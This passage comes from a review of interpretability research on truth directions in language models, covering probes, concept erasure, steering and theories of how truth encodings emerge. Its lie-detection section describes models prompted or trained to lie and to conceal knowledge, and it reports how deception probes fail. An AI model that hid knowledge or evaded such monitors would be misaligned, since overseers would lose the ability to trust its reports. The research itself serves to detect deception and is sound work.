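*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports much better transfer in chat models. Probes trained to detect whether a user's claim was wrong had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on ordinary true and false statements in three models, and 0.61 in a fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The directions for the two tasks were related but not identical, with ordinary cosine similarities of 0.44 to 0.73 in six models.

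Pandey attributes the disagreement to the type of probe, arguing that mean differences capture what the tasks share while trained probes also fit details of one task. But the reported AUROCs come from trained logistic-regression probes, so this can't fully explain the gap. The choice of examples may matter more. Pandey used the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model replied, whether or not it went on to agree. Ying and colleagues used the model's reply, and only when it had given in. Llama-70B gave in on 8.5% of questions, and more often when it was less confident, so these may be cases where the model represents the truth less clearly. To reduce this problem, Ying and colleagues kept only questions where the model had originally given its answer a probability above 0.5.

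### Removing directions

Training a joint probe finds a general direction, but finding directions that work in only one domain takes more effort. Ying and colleagues found them with a four-step version of iterative nullspace projection, a method that repeatedly removes directions from the activations.

1. Train a probe on all domains and scale its weights to a vector v of length 1.
2. Replace every activation x with x − (v·x)v, which has a score of 0 along v.
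3. Train a new probe on the changed activations and repeat. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones.
4. After removing several general directions, train probes on one domain at a time in the same way.

Before the last step, they also removed directions shared by some of the domains. The first general direction was at least 85% accurate in every domain, and the next four also worked well. The later, domain-specific directions were accurate in their own domain but mostly close to chance elsewhere.

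The number of directions found this way doesn't measure how many truth representations the model has. For example, in the four activations used earlier to compare logistic regression with the mass-mean probe, truth varies only along (1, 0), but the best separator is (1, −1). The table shows the results of removing this separator and of using another method, LEACE.

| Activation | Label | Topic | Separator removed | After LEACE |
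|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | true | A | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| (0, −1) | true | B | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| (0, 1) | false | A | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| (−2, −1) | false | B | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, −1) |

After we remove the separator, a second probe along (1, 1) still has an AUROC of 0.75, because the average activations for true and false statements still differ. Repeating the search would therefore yield two truth directions, although the example has only one.

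LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes this difference. Belrose and colleagues introduced it in *LEACE* (2023) as a way to erase a concept from activations while changing them as little as possible. When the concept has two classes, the formula simplifies to

x′ = x − θ · [θᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [θᵀΣ⁻¹θ]

where θ is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance of all the activations. LEACE uses Σ⁻¹θ to measure how much of the concept an activation contains, and then moves the activation along θ to cancel it. In the example, θ is (2, 0) and Σ⁻¹θ is (2, −2). The activation (2, 1) has a score of 2, which we divide by θᵀΣ⁻¹θ = 4 to get 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 × (2, 0) leaves (1, 1), the same point that the false statement on that topic reaches.

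After LEACE, no linear classifier can do better than one that ignores the activation, a condition called linear guardedness. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) cautions that some linear scores can still have an AUROC other than 0.5, because two classes can have the same mean score and still rank differently.

Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one truth type at a time and then trained new probes on the changed activations. Probes for the erased type fell to chance, while probes for the other types remained almost perfect on their own data. Some of these probes still transferred to certain domains but failed on others, and the pattern depended on the erased type. This is evidence against a single shared direction, since erasing it should affect every domain similarly.

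They also fitted a mathematical model to these results, in which directions shared by three to six domains accounted for most of the transfer. However, the fit penalised the total number of dimensions, which favours shared directions because a single one can account for transfer between many pairs of domains.

The evidence for strictly domain-specific truth directions is weaker. A direction that works only on fictional statements might represent truth in fiction or a quirk in how Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the statements, phrased the false ones.

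### Steering with general and specific directions

If a direction represents only a quirk of one dataset, adding it should not make a model more truthful. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-8B with 1,024 factual questions, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name. They added each direction at layer 15 and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

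The average change was +0.05 for the 14 domain-specific directions and −0.07 for the general direction. With natural logarithms, this means that the domain-specific directions made the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one, while the general direction made it about 7% less likely. The effects were largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11, and minimal where it initially favoured the wrong one. So the domain-specific directions mainly made the model more confident in answers it already preferred.

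Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of domain-specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. The specific directions in this experiment can't be the components, because the procedure made them perpendicular to the general direction. Also, because small additions have roughly additive effects, a combination of components that influence the output should usually influence it too.

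The general direction made both answers more likely, but it increased the probability of the wrong one more. A plausible reason is that it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which has little to do with these questions. The sycophancy-specific direction lowered the score even more than the general one, while many of the helpful directions came from datasets of facts.

The vectors were also weights from logistic regression, which classifies statements as true or false well but was much less effective than the mean difference at changing LLaMA-2-13B's judgements. The general direction might therefore detect something that the model uses and still be a poor vector to add. The steering result is a good reason not to use this direction to improve factual answers, but it is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use general information about truth. Removing that information with LEACE while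 the model answers would test more directly whether the model uses it.

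## Statement truth, answer correctness and lying

Researchers use "truth" for several properties that a probe might detect. Suppose a prompt quotes a quiz card that says "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and asks the model to name the capital. The correct answer is Canberra. The table lists five hypothetical outcomes.

| Usual answer | Told to lie? | Answer given | Correct? | Probability of that answer | Contradicts usual answer? |
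|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | No | Canberra | Yes | High | No |
| Canberra, by a small margin | No | Canberra | Yes | Low | No |
| Sydney | No | Sydney | No | High | No |
| Canberra | Yes | Sydney | No | High | Yes |
| Sydney | Yes | Canberra | Yes | High | Yes |

A probe for whether the card is true should give the same result in every case, because the card is always false. A probe for correctness should separate the Canberra answers from the Sydney answers. A probe for confidence should identify the second case, where the answer is little more than a guess. A lie detector should flag the last two cases, where the model gives an answer it represents as false, even though one of those answers is correct.

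The truth of the card concerns text the model reads, while the other three properties concern its own output. Poulis and colleagues treat these as separate lines of research. The properties are hard to tell apart in practice because answers to easy questions are usually correct, confident and honest all at once.

### Answers that the model writes

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets in their own words. They then trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was correct. Because the answers could be long, they looked for the exact answer tokens, the ones that would change whether the answer is correct if they were replaced. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", these are the tokens of "Hartford". The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct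 on trivia, on Winobias (which tests what a pronoun refers to) and on maths.

| Method | TriviaQA | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method using only the model's output | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Most probes also did better than chance on datasets they had not been trained on. However, Orgad and colleagues counted a reversed ranking as a success, so an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7. A score based only on the model's output probabilities usually did about as well as the probes. The probes beat it mainly when the training and test tasks needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific notions of truth. Much of what transfers between tasks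 may also be the model's confidence, which its output probabilities reflect too.

Their study of errors gives some support to this second reading. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of answers. The probes were good at recognising questions that produced more than ten different answers (AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90), but much worse at recognising questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67).

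The activations still contain some information about correctness that the model's usual answer doesn't reflect. When Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among the 30 answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions. The gains were large for questions that the model usually answered wrongly but occasionally got right. These questions left a lot of room for improvement because their most common answer is wrong by definition.

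*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model will choose. The first was consistently more accurate than the model's own answers, and the second often exceeded 90% accuracy. The activations therefore contain information about both options, even when they differ. Since both probes were trained on each benchmark, some of the first probe's advantage may come from patterns in the benchmark's questions.

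### Correctness or confidence

A probe can predict whether a model will answer a question correctly before the model answers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) took activations at the last token of each question. They used the difference between the mean activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong as a direction. They trained this direction on trivia and tested it on other datasets, in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared it with the confidence the model stated when asked, and with a classifier that used only another model's numerical summary of the question's text. The AUROCs below are for Llama-3.3-70B.

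| Test questions | Direction | Stated confidence | Question text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The direction transferred well to facts and simple arithmetic but not to word problems. It needed few examples, since 160 already gave robust results.

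It seems to measure confidence more than correctness. When some models replied "I don't know" to a question, the score was even lower than for questions they answered wrongly. Among Mistral-7B's correct answers about birth years, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. Its high-scoring errors were often near misses, such as 1892 instead of 1882 for the writer A. A. Milne. In the Sydney example, such a probe would probably give a high score to a model with a firmly learned misconception.

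Misconceptions are therefore the best test for separating correctness from confidence. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared probes with P(True), the probability a model assigns to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. On three ordinary datasets in Qwen2-7B, P(True) had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 and their internal score had 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA's misconceptions, P(True) fell to 0.48 while the internal score stayed at 0.93.

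That internal score is very simple. Let d_c and d_i be the distances from an activation to the average correct and average incorrect one, after projection onto a few useful dimensions. The score is

1 / (1 + exp(d_c − d_i))

An activation at distance 2 from the average for correct answers and 3 from the average for incorrect ones scores 0.73. In 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters, results were best with 2 to 8 dimensions and got worse with more. In nine of these models, this distance rule and other geometric classifiers came within 0.02 of a trained linear probe. Steering Qwen2-7B along the probe's direction changed its error rate on TruthfulQA from 61% at the strongest negative setting to 52% at the strongest positive one.

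The result on misconceptions doesn't prove that the probe detects correctness in general. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on the three ordinary datasets, so they may partly detect something specific to how TruthfulQA's answers differ. Cho and colleagues ran controls and found that length and paraphrasing don't explain the result. Training on several datasets raised transfer AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 in models trained to follow instructions.

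Cho and colleagues also fed the models prewritten answers. In terms of the Sydney example, what they call correctness is the truth of text that the model reads. Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction computed from prewritten answers worked well for choosing among multiple-choice options, but not for choosing among answers that a model had written itself. When they used it to choose among five such answers, accuracy on trivia fell from 36.0% to 35.3%, although perfect choices would have reached 46.7%. They attribute this to the different format of the answers.

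They also found that an activation can change a lot simply because an answer is present. The average difference in activation between a question with its correct answer and the same question without an answer was very consistent, but using it to select an option in three small models gave the right one only 26% to 35% of the time. Using the difference between correct and wrong answers raised this to 45% to 67%.

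### The world, the text or the role

The location of Paris doesn't depend on the prompt, so a probe that tracked only the world would ignore the surrounding text. Schouten and colleagues tested this by putting a premise, marked "correct" or "incorrect", before each hypothesis. They used two datasets. In one, the premise described a picture that the model was not given, such as "Four children are playing in some water", and the hypothesis was "The children are wet". The other was the school science dataset from their steering experiment. The table gives the average probability that a logistic-regression probe in LLaMA-2-7B assigned to the hypothesis.

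| Premise | Marked as | Pictures | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the hypothesis | Correct | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Supports the hypothesis | Incorrect | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Contradicts the hypothesis | Incorrect | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Contradicts the hypothesis | Correct | 0.10 | 0.10 |

This probe had premises in its training data. Probes trained without premises also responded to them, but less strongly, with averages of 0.78 and 0.24 for science when the premise was marked correct. Some hypotheses are easy to classify without a premise, which can account for part of the gap in the table.

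Some of this sensitivity does not come from reasoning about the text. When probes were trained without premises, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters typically changed the probability about as much as the relevant premise did. Training with premises reduced this effect but did not remove it.

Instructions can change the activations too. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements honestly, neutrally or deceptively. On affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 97% under honest instructions to 10% under deceptive ones, but Mistral-7B's fell only from 96% to 92%. Under all three instructions, probes in Llama and Gemma models could predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False".

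Long and colleagues suggest that the factual information survives and that later layers reverse the answer. Their probes can't establish this. When a model reliably lies, its answer is the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts the truth also predicts the answer with the sign reversed, and vice versa.

They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama, the features under honest and deceptive instructions differed most around layers 10 to 16, and a few features switched on or off. Honest and neutral instructions gave very similar features. Some of the change under deceptive instructions may come from words such as "dishonest" in the prompt. Long and colleagues also did not intervene on the features to test whether they cause the false answers.

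In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues found a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B using yes–no questions with no preceding text. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. After this, false answers scored higher than true ones along the same direction.

That direction might only have tracked which answer was appropriate, so they trained another with opposite-day examples included. The new direction kept its sign on opposite day. It still reversed during longer role-play conversations, but only for questions related to the role. In one conversation, the model's character made spiritual claims about chakras and eventually called itself a god. The direction then ranked false answers about those claims above true ones, while the scores for basic science facts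 stayed roughly the same.

Replaying another model's script had a similar effect to a conversation the model wrote itself, while a science fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect. The probe therefore seems to follow real-world truth on general facts and the role on subjects the role concerns. This complicates monitoring because a check on general facts could suggest that the probe still works when it has already reversed on the topic of the conversation.

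### Detecting lies

Lie detectors face this problem because many training sets produce lies by assigning the model a role. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built several such detectors in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. One probe is trained on scientific facts that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest, using the activations on all but the last five tokens of each fact. Another is trained on short role-plays in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The first probe's training set includes the same facts under both instructions, so the probe can succeed by detecting the instruction rather than whether the text is true.

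In the headline result, a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

When lies are rare, even a 1% false alarm rate can make most alarms false. If 100 of 100,000 responses were lies, the corrected detector would catch about 73 of them and wrongly flag 999 honest responses, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

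Cooney and colleagues then tested four detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The detectors were two activation probes, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a language model that read the tested model's written reasoning. For one of the probes, Did-You-Lie, the researchers ask the model whether it has just lied and read the activations at its reply. When prompts told models to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

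They worked less well on models trained to lie. It is hard to establish that such a model is lying, because a model trained to say that the sky is green may now represent this as true, or may only have learned to give that reply. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed what they were hiding. For example, one model wrote in its reasoning that the user was female and chose feminine word forms in French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

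On these models, Did-You-Lie had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of lies and of honest answers classified correctly) of 0.65. The other probe and the probability classifier scored about 0.5, which is chance. On prompted lies in the original models, the figures had been 0.81 to 0.85. Reading the written reasoning still gave 0.82, but the comparison favours this method because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning showed that they were lying.

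Von Klinski and colleagues tried to find out what the probes detect instead of lies. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half written as an ordinary assistant and half as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. A probe could separate the two kinds of response by detecting the character's prompt, so they also placed both kinds after the same character prompt.

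Three more tests reversed the usual link between truth and another property. In the likelihood test, earlier examples rewarded wrong answers, which made another wrong answer more likely. In the belief test, the model played a character who privately believed something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13. In the compliance test, only the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction. If the prompt asked for square brackets, the options for 7 + 6 might be "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

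| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare factual statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Factual statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-plays with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
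| Facts in a chat, plus forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions did well when the prompts differed but fell below chance when they were the same. In that case it tended to score true answers as more deceptive than false ones, so no threshold could make it a useful detector. All the earlier probes in the table also failed the compliance test, mostly by ranking the answer that broke the formatting rule as the lie.

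The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They added training examples in which they instructed the model to answer incorrectly, but labelled each answer by whether it was factually correct. Wrong answers in these examples were both likely and compliant with the instruction, so the probe's perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising. Its results on the characters are better evidence because it was not trained on them. The list of confounders is probably incomplete, because in Gemma 4 Did-You-Lie scored almost perfectly on all three tests but only 0.17 when the answers shared a character's prompt.

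These experiments also leave open whether the successful probe detects lying or only falsehood. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, even if the answer fits the role the model is playing. Cooney and colleagues warn that role-play may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case they would not call the answer a lie. Both groups kept only questions that the model normally answers correctly, so their question sets cannot produce the case in the last row of the Sydney example, where a model with a misconception tries to lie and tells the truth.

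### Statements that are neither true nor false

All these probes treat a statement as either true or false for the model. A linear probe gives every input a score, even a sentence about a city that doesn't exist. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore designed their probe, sAwMIL, to sort statements into true, false and neither, where the "neither" class consists of statements about invented things.

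The method trains its probe with multiple-instance learning, which treats a statement as a collection of token activations with one label, so training can find the informative tokens. It then uses conformal prediction on held-out labelled statements to set the score required before the probe assigns a label, so the probe can abstain when the evidence is weak.

A hypothetical example shows why two classes may not be enough. True statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and statements about invented things at (0.5, 2). The mean difference between true and false is (2, 0), which gives the statements about invented things a score of 1. A two-way probe with its threshold at 0 would classify them as true. The second coordinate distinguishes them from the other two groups, but the probe does not use it.

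Across 16 models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found a third signal distinct from those for true and false. They also found that the signals for true and false are not symmetric, although a two-way probe treats evidence against one as evidence for the other. Common probes did not give a reliable direction that transferred between datasets, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model.

The third signal may reflect unfamiliar names rather than the model classifying a statement as neither true nor false. Testing statements about the locations of obscure but real towns would help separate these explanations, because such statements are true or false even if the model has never learned which.

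## Why training would produce a truth direction

Pretraining penalises a language model only for giving the next token a low probability. It doesn't label sentences as true or false, and when a text contains errors, the model does best by predicting them. If training produces a truth direction, it is presumably because representing whether earlier text was true helps the model predict what follows.

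### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can give the second a higher probability, which lowers its loss.

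For evidence, they used *MAVEN-FACT*, a dataset by Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) that labels whether events mentioned in articles happened. Among 71,274 events with a definite label, 2.09% had not happened. If these were scattered at random, 0.044% of pairs of events from the same article would consist of two that had not happened, but the actual figure was 0.090%. So when one event in an article had not happened, the chance that another had not happened either rose from about 2% to about 4%.

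This correlation is weak, and it concerns whether events happened, while the hypothesis concerns whether claims are true. The annotators judged each event from the text alone, so "false" means that, according to the article, the event did not happen. For example, "The planned attack never took place" is a true sentence about a false event. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain in *MAVEN* that the articles come from Wikipedia, although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news. A Wikipedia article about a cancelled project could mention several events that never happened without making a false claim. False claims may plausibly cluster too, but these figures don't show that.

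### A hidden truth bit

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether such clustering could produce a truth direction by training small models on artificial sequences of the form x y x′ y′, such as "Paris France Lima Peru". The subjects are x and x′, their attributes are y and y′, and every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). For each sequence, a hidden bit T is 1 with probability ρ and 0 otherwise. Both attributes are correct if T is 1 and random if T is 0.

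A model that knows the facts can infer T before it has to predict y′. If y differs from g(x), T must be 0, and if y matches g(x), T is almost certainly 1. Without using T, the best the model can do is to give g(x′) a probability of about ρ and spread the rest over the other attributes. With T, it can be certain after a true pair and spread its prediction evenly after a false one. When there are many attributes, the average saving in loss is the binary entropy of ρ:

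H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This saving is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. In the second case, most of it comes from the rare false sequences. Knowing T saves about 6.6 bits on each false sequence and about 0.014 bits on each true one.

### From a mismatch to a direction

The simplest version of the model has one layer and fixed attention. At each position, it multiplies the tokens so far by a trained matrix W, averages the results and adds the average to the current activation. It then divides the activation by its length, a simplified form of the normalisation that language models use. Each token has one coordinate that marks it as an input and another that holds its score as the next token. Each position also has a coordinate.

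In the trained W, each subject lowers its own input coordinate and raises the score of its correct attribute. Each attribute raises the input coordinate of the subject it belongs to and lowers its own score. The table shows these contributions when all the coefficients are 1.

| Tokens | Input "Paris" | Input "Tokyo" | Score of "France" | Score of "Japan" | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
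| Paris | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Japan | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paris + France | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris + Japan | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 |

"France" cancels everything "Paris" contributed, while "Japan" cancels none of it, so the combined contribution has squared length 0 for the true pair and 4 for the false one.

No linear probe can use this difference yet. "Tokyo France" contributes (1, −1, −1, 1), the negative of what "Paris Japan" contributes, so the activations of the two false pairs have the same sum as those of the two true pairs. Their scores along any direction therefore also have equal sums, so no threshold can put both true pairs on one side and both false pairs on the other.

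Normalisation lets a linear probe detect the difference between true and false pairs. At the attribute, the activation contains 1 for the attribute, 1 for its position, and half of the combined contribution, because the model averages over two tokens. (The positions also contribute through W, but with these coefficients their contributions cancel.) The squared length is 2 for a true pair and 2 + 4/4 = 3 for a false one. Normalisation divides the activation by its length, so the position coordinate becomes 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for true pairs and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for false ones, and a probe that reads only this coordinate separates them perfectly. The same direction works for every fact, because the coordinate's value depends only on how much of the contribution is left over.

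The leftover also affects the next prediction. If the next subject is "Lima", only "Peru" has a raised score after "Paris France". After "Paris Japan", "France" still has a raised score, equal to that of "Peru", and the division shrinks both scores because the activation is longer. The effect is small when the coefficients are 1 and grows as they increase. With 20 subjects, coefficients of 5 and no contribution from the positions, the model's formula gives "Peru" a probability of about 98% after the true pair and 36% after the false one.

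Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of the setup, three steps of gradient descent are enough to approximately produce this structure. W first learns to map "Paris" to "France". Because of the normalisation, W can then improve the model's predictions by removing irrelevant content from the activation. When the model predicts what follows "Lima", the contribution from "Paris" is irrelevant, and in true sequences "France" determines exactly what to subtract.

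None of this requires false sequences, and the toy model separated true from false after training on true sequences alone. This suggests that a truth direction could be a by-product of recalling facts, even without co-occurrence. But when the model also learned where to attend, training only on true sequences led it to ignore the first pair, and no truth direction appeared. With false sequences in the training data, continuing to attend to the first pair would improve such a model's predictions.

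### Memorisation before truth

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained every part of one-layer models, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, the models had memorised the facts and predicted the correct attribute on over 99% of true sequences. They were almost as confident in the correct attribute on false sequences, where the attribute given was random.

Truth abruptly became linearly readable after about 7,500 batches. By then, the models had seen roughly a million sequences, only about 10,000 of them false. At about the same time, they became less confident of the memorised attribute on false sequences. It makes sense that the models memorised the facts first, because a model can't detect a mismatch before it knows the fact. Making false sequences rarer delayed the change, but it still happened at ρ = 0.999.

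As in the worked example, probes succeeded only after normalisation. Three-layer models usually detected the mismatch at the first attribute, then copied the result to the second subject, where it was needed.

The same phases appeared in small transformers trained on sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements. Ravfogel and colleagues made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same kind, then joined sentences in pairs that were both true or both false. The models first memorised the facts, then developed a linear encoding of truth and became less certain on false pairs. This shows that the result doesn't depend on the artificial format, but the researchers had still constructed the data so that the two sentences in a pair always matched in truth value.

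### Tests on pretrained models

If pretrained models have learned that false statements tend to appear together, false context should make them less likely to give correct answers. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in Llama-3-8B with sentences about the languages people speak. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. Steering with the difference between the mean activations for true and false sentences tended to raise this probability, even after false context.

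These results fit the hypothesis but have another possible explanation. Two sentences that give the wrong language are also examples of the task of naming a wrong language, so in-context learning could lower the probability of the correct answer without any general representation of truth.

Ravfogel and colleagues also examined Pythia-6.9B, an open model with copies saved throughout training. They placed statements after true or false context and measured how often the model completed them correctly, how much more spread out its predictions were after false context (the entropy gap), and how well a probe could tell the two contexts apart.

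| Training step | Correct completions | Entropy gap | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.329 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

The phases overlap here, with all three measures rising from early on. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this happens because training keeps introducing new facts. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where truth becomes readable gradually over many layers. The toy model therefore shows one way a truth direction can arise, and large models probably also use other mechanisms.

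The experiments also covered only one relation at a time, such as where people work, so they don't explain why a direction learned from number comparisons should transfer to Spanish vocabulary. The toy mechanism detects only whether a subject and an attribute belong together. It would presumably treat "Paris is not in France" as a match, so it explains the association-like directions of early layers better than it explains a truth direction that also works on negated statements.

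### Which components write the direction

Vicidomini looked for the components that write the truth direction in 14 pretrained models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Vicidomini used pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the attribute was correct, and recorded the activations at the full stop.

At the layer where truth was easiest to read, the output of the attention heads separated true sentences from false ones better than the output of the MLP did in all 14 models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROC was 0.85 for attention and 0.73 for the MLP. The design of the experiment partly explains this advantage, because the full stop is the same in true and false sentences, so information about truth can reach it only through attention. MLPs at earlier positions may still have helped to compare the subject with the attribute.

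Around and after this layer, the MLPs' output mostly pointed against the truth direction, while attention's output pointed along it. In Llama-3.2-3B, attention raised true statements relative to false ones by 1.63 standard deviations just before the peak, and the MLP lowered them by 1.43. The clearest exception was the larger of two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many MLPs. In that model, the MLP output raised true statements relative to false ones at the corresponding layer. Phi-2, which runs attention and the MLP in parallel, followed the general pattern, contrary to Vicidomini's prediction.

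Switching off the MLPs in the three layers after the peak made truth easier to read in all nine models tested, raising the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.21. Removing only the part of the MLP's output along the truth direction raised the AUROC in 17 of 18 tests, but by just 0.014 on average. Removing a random direction changed almost nothing. The MLPs therefore do weaken the truth direction, but this accounts for little of its decline in later layers. In three models, removing the rest of the MLP's output made truth harder to read further on, so later layers seem to use some of that output.

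These measurements were made on trained models, so they can't show why training produced the direction. In these models, attention plays a central role in carrying information about truth, as it does in the toy model, though the toy model had no MLP that could have carried it instead.

### Truth, frequency and consistency

In the toy data, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject. The errors are random, so no single false attribute comes close to it in frequency. Real misconceptions differ because many people repeat the same one.

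Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how much this matters by training models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared with a correct and an incorrect solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the total probability across that solution and every possible error. Matching the training frequencies would have given 50%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got 48.8%, slightly under half because the false solutions were shorter. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed a similar contrast. Models still slightly favoured the correct answers over one type of consistent false rule, so consistency doesn't fully determine the outcome.

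Frequency mattered more. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% followed it, the model preferred the false solution in 90%. Krestnikov did not examine activations, but the results suggest that if a misconception were more common than the fact, the toy model would memorise the misconception as g(x) and its truth direction would label it true.

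Probes trained on TruthfulQA can distinguish common misconceptions from correct answers in large models. Those models must therefore have information beyond how common each answer is, possibly about who tends to give it.

### Truthful personas

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models learn about truth by learning about the writers of their training text. Health agencies and encyclopedias, for example, are usually accurate and also share features such as a formal style. A model could group such sources into a truthful "persona" and infer from the context whether the current writer belongs to it. If the writer seems to belong, the model could favour a fact over a more common misconception.

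The two accounts are closely related, since having both reliable and unreliable writers would make true claims tend to appear together, and false claims likewise. But Joshi and colleagues' account requires truthful writers to share features that the model can detect. Ravfogel and colleagues removed all stylistic cues from their data, and their toy model used only memorised facts to assess whether the first claim was true.

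To test the persona account, Joshi and colleagues trained small models on equations from several artificial agents. Each operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers arbitrarily chose one as true. In one dataset, some agents usually used the true meaning of every operator and others usually used the false one. In a second dataset, each agent was truthful about different operators, so no group was truthful in general.

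Only the models trained with a truthful group consistently extended an agent's behaviour to an operator they had not seen that agent use. Models trained without one gave false answers even for a new agent that had been truthful on every operator so far. Probes were also better at predicting whether the next answer would be true when there was a truthful group. The choice of which meaning counted as true was arbitrary, so the models had learned which agents agree with one another, and that agreement need not have anything to do with accuracy.

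The evidence from a real language model is weaker. A probe could predict from the question alone whether Alpaca would answer truthfully, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only about 65%. Like other probes that use only the question, it may partly detect how confident the model is.

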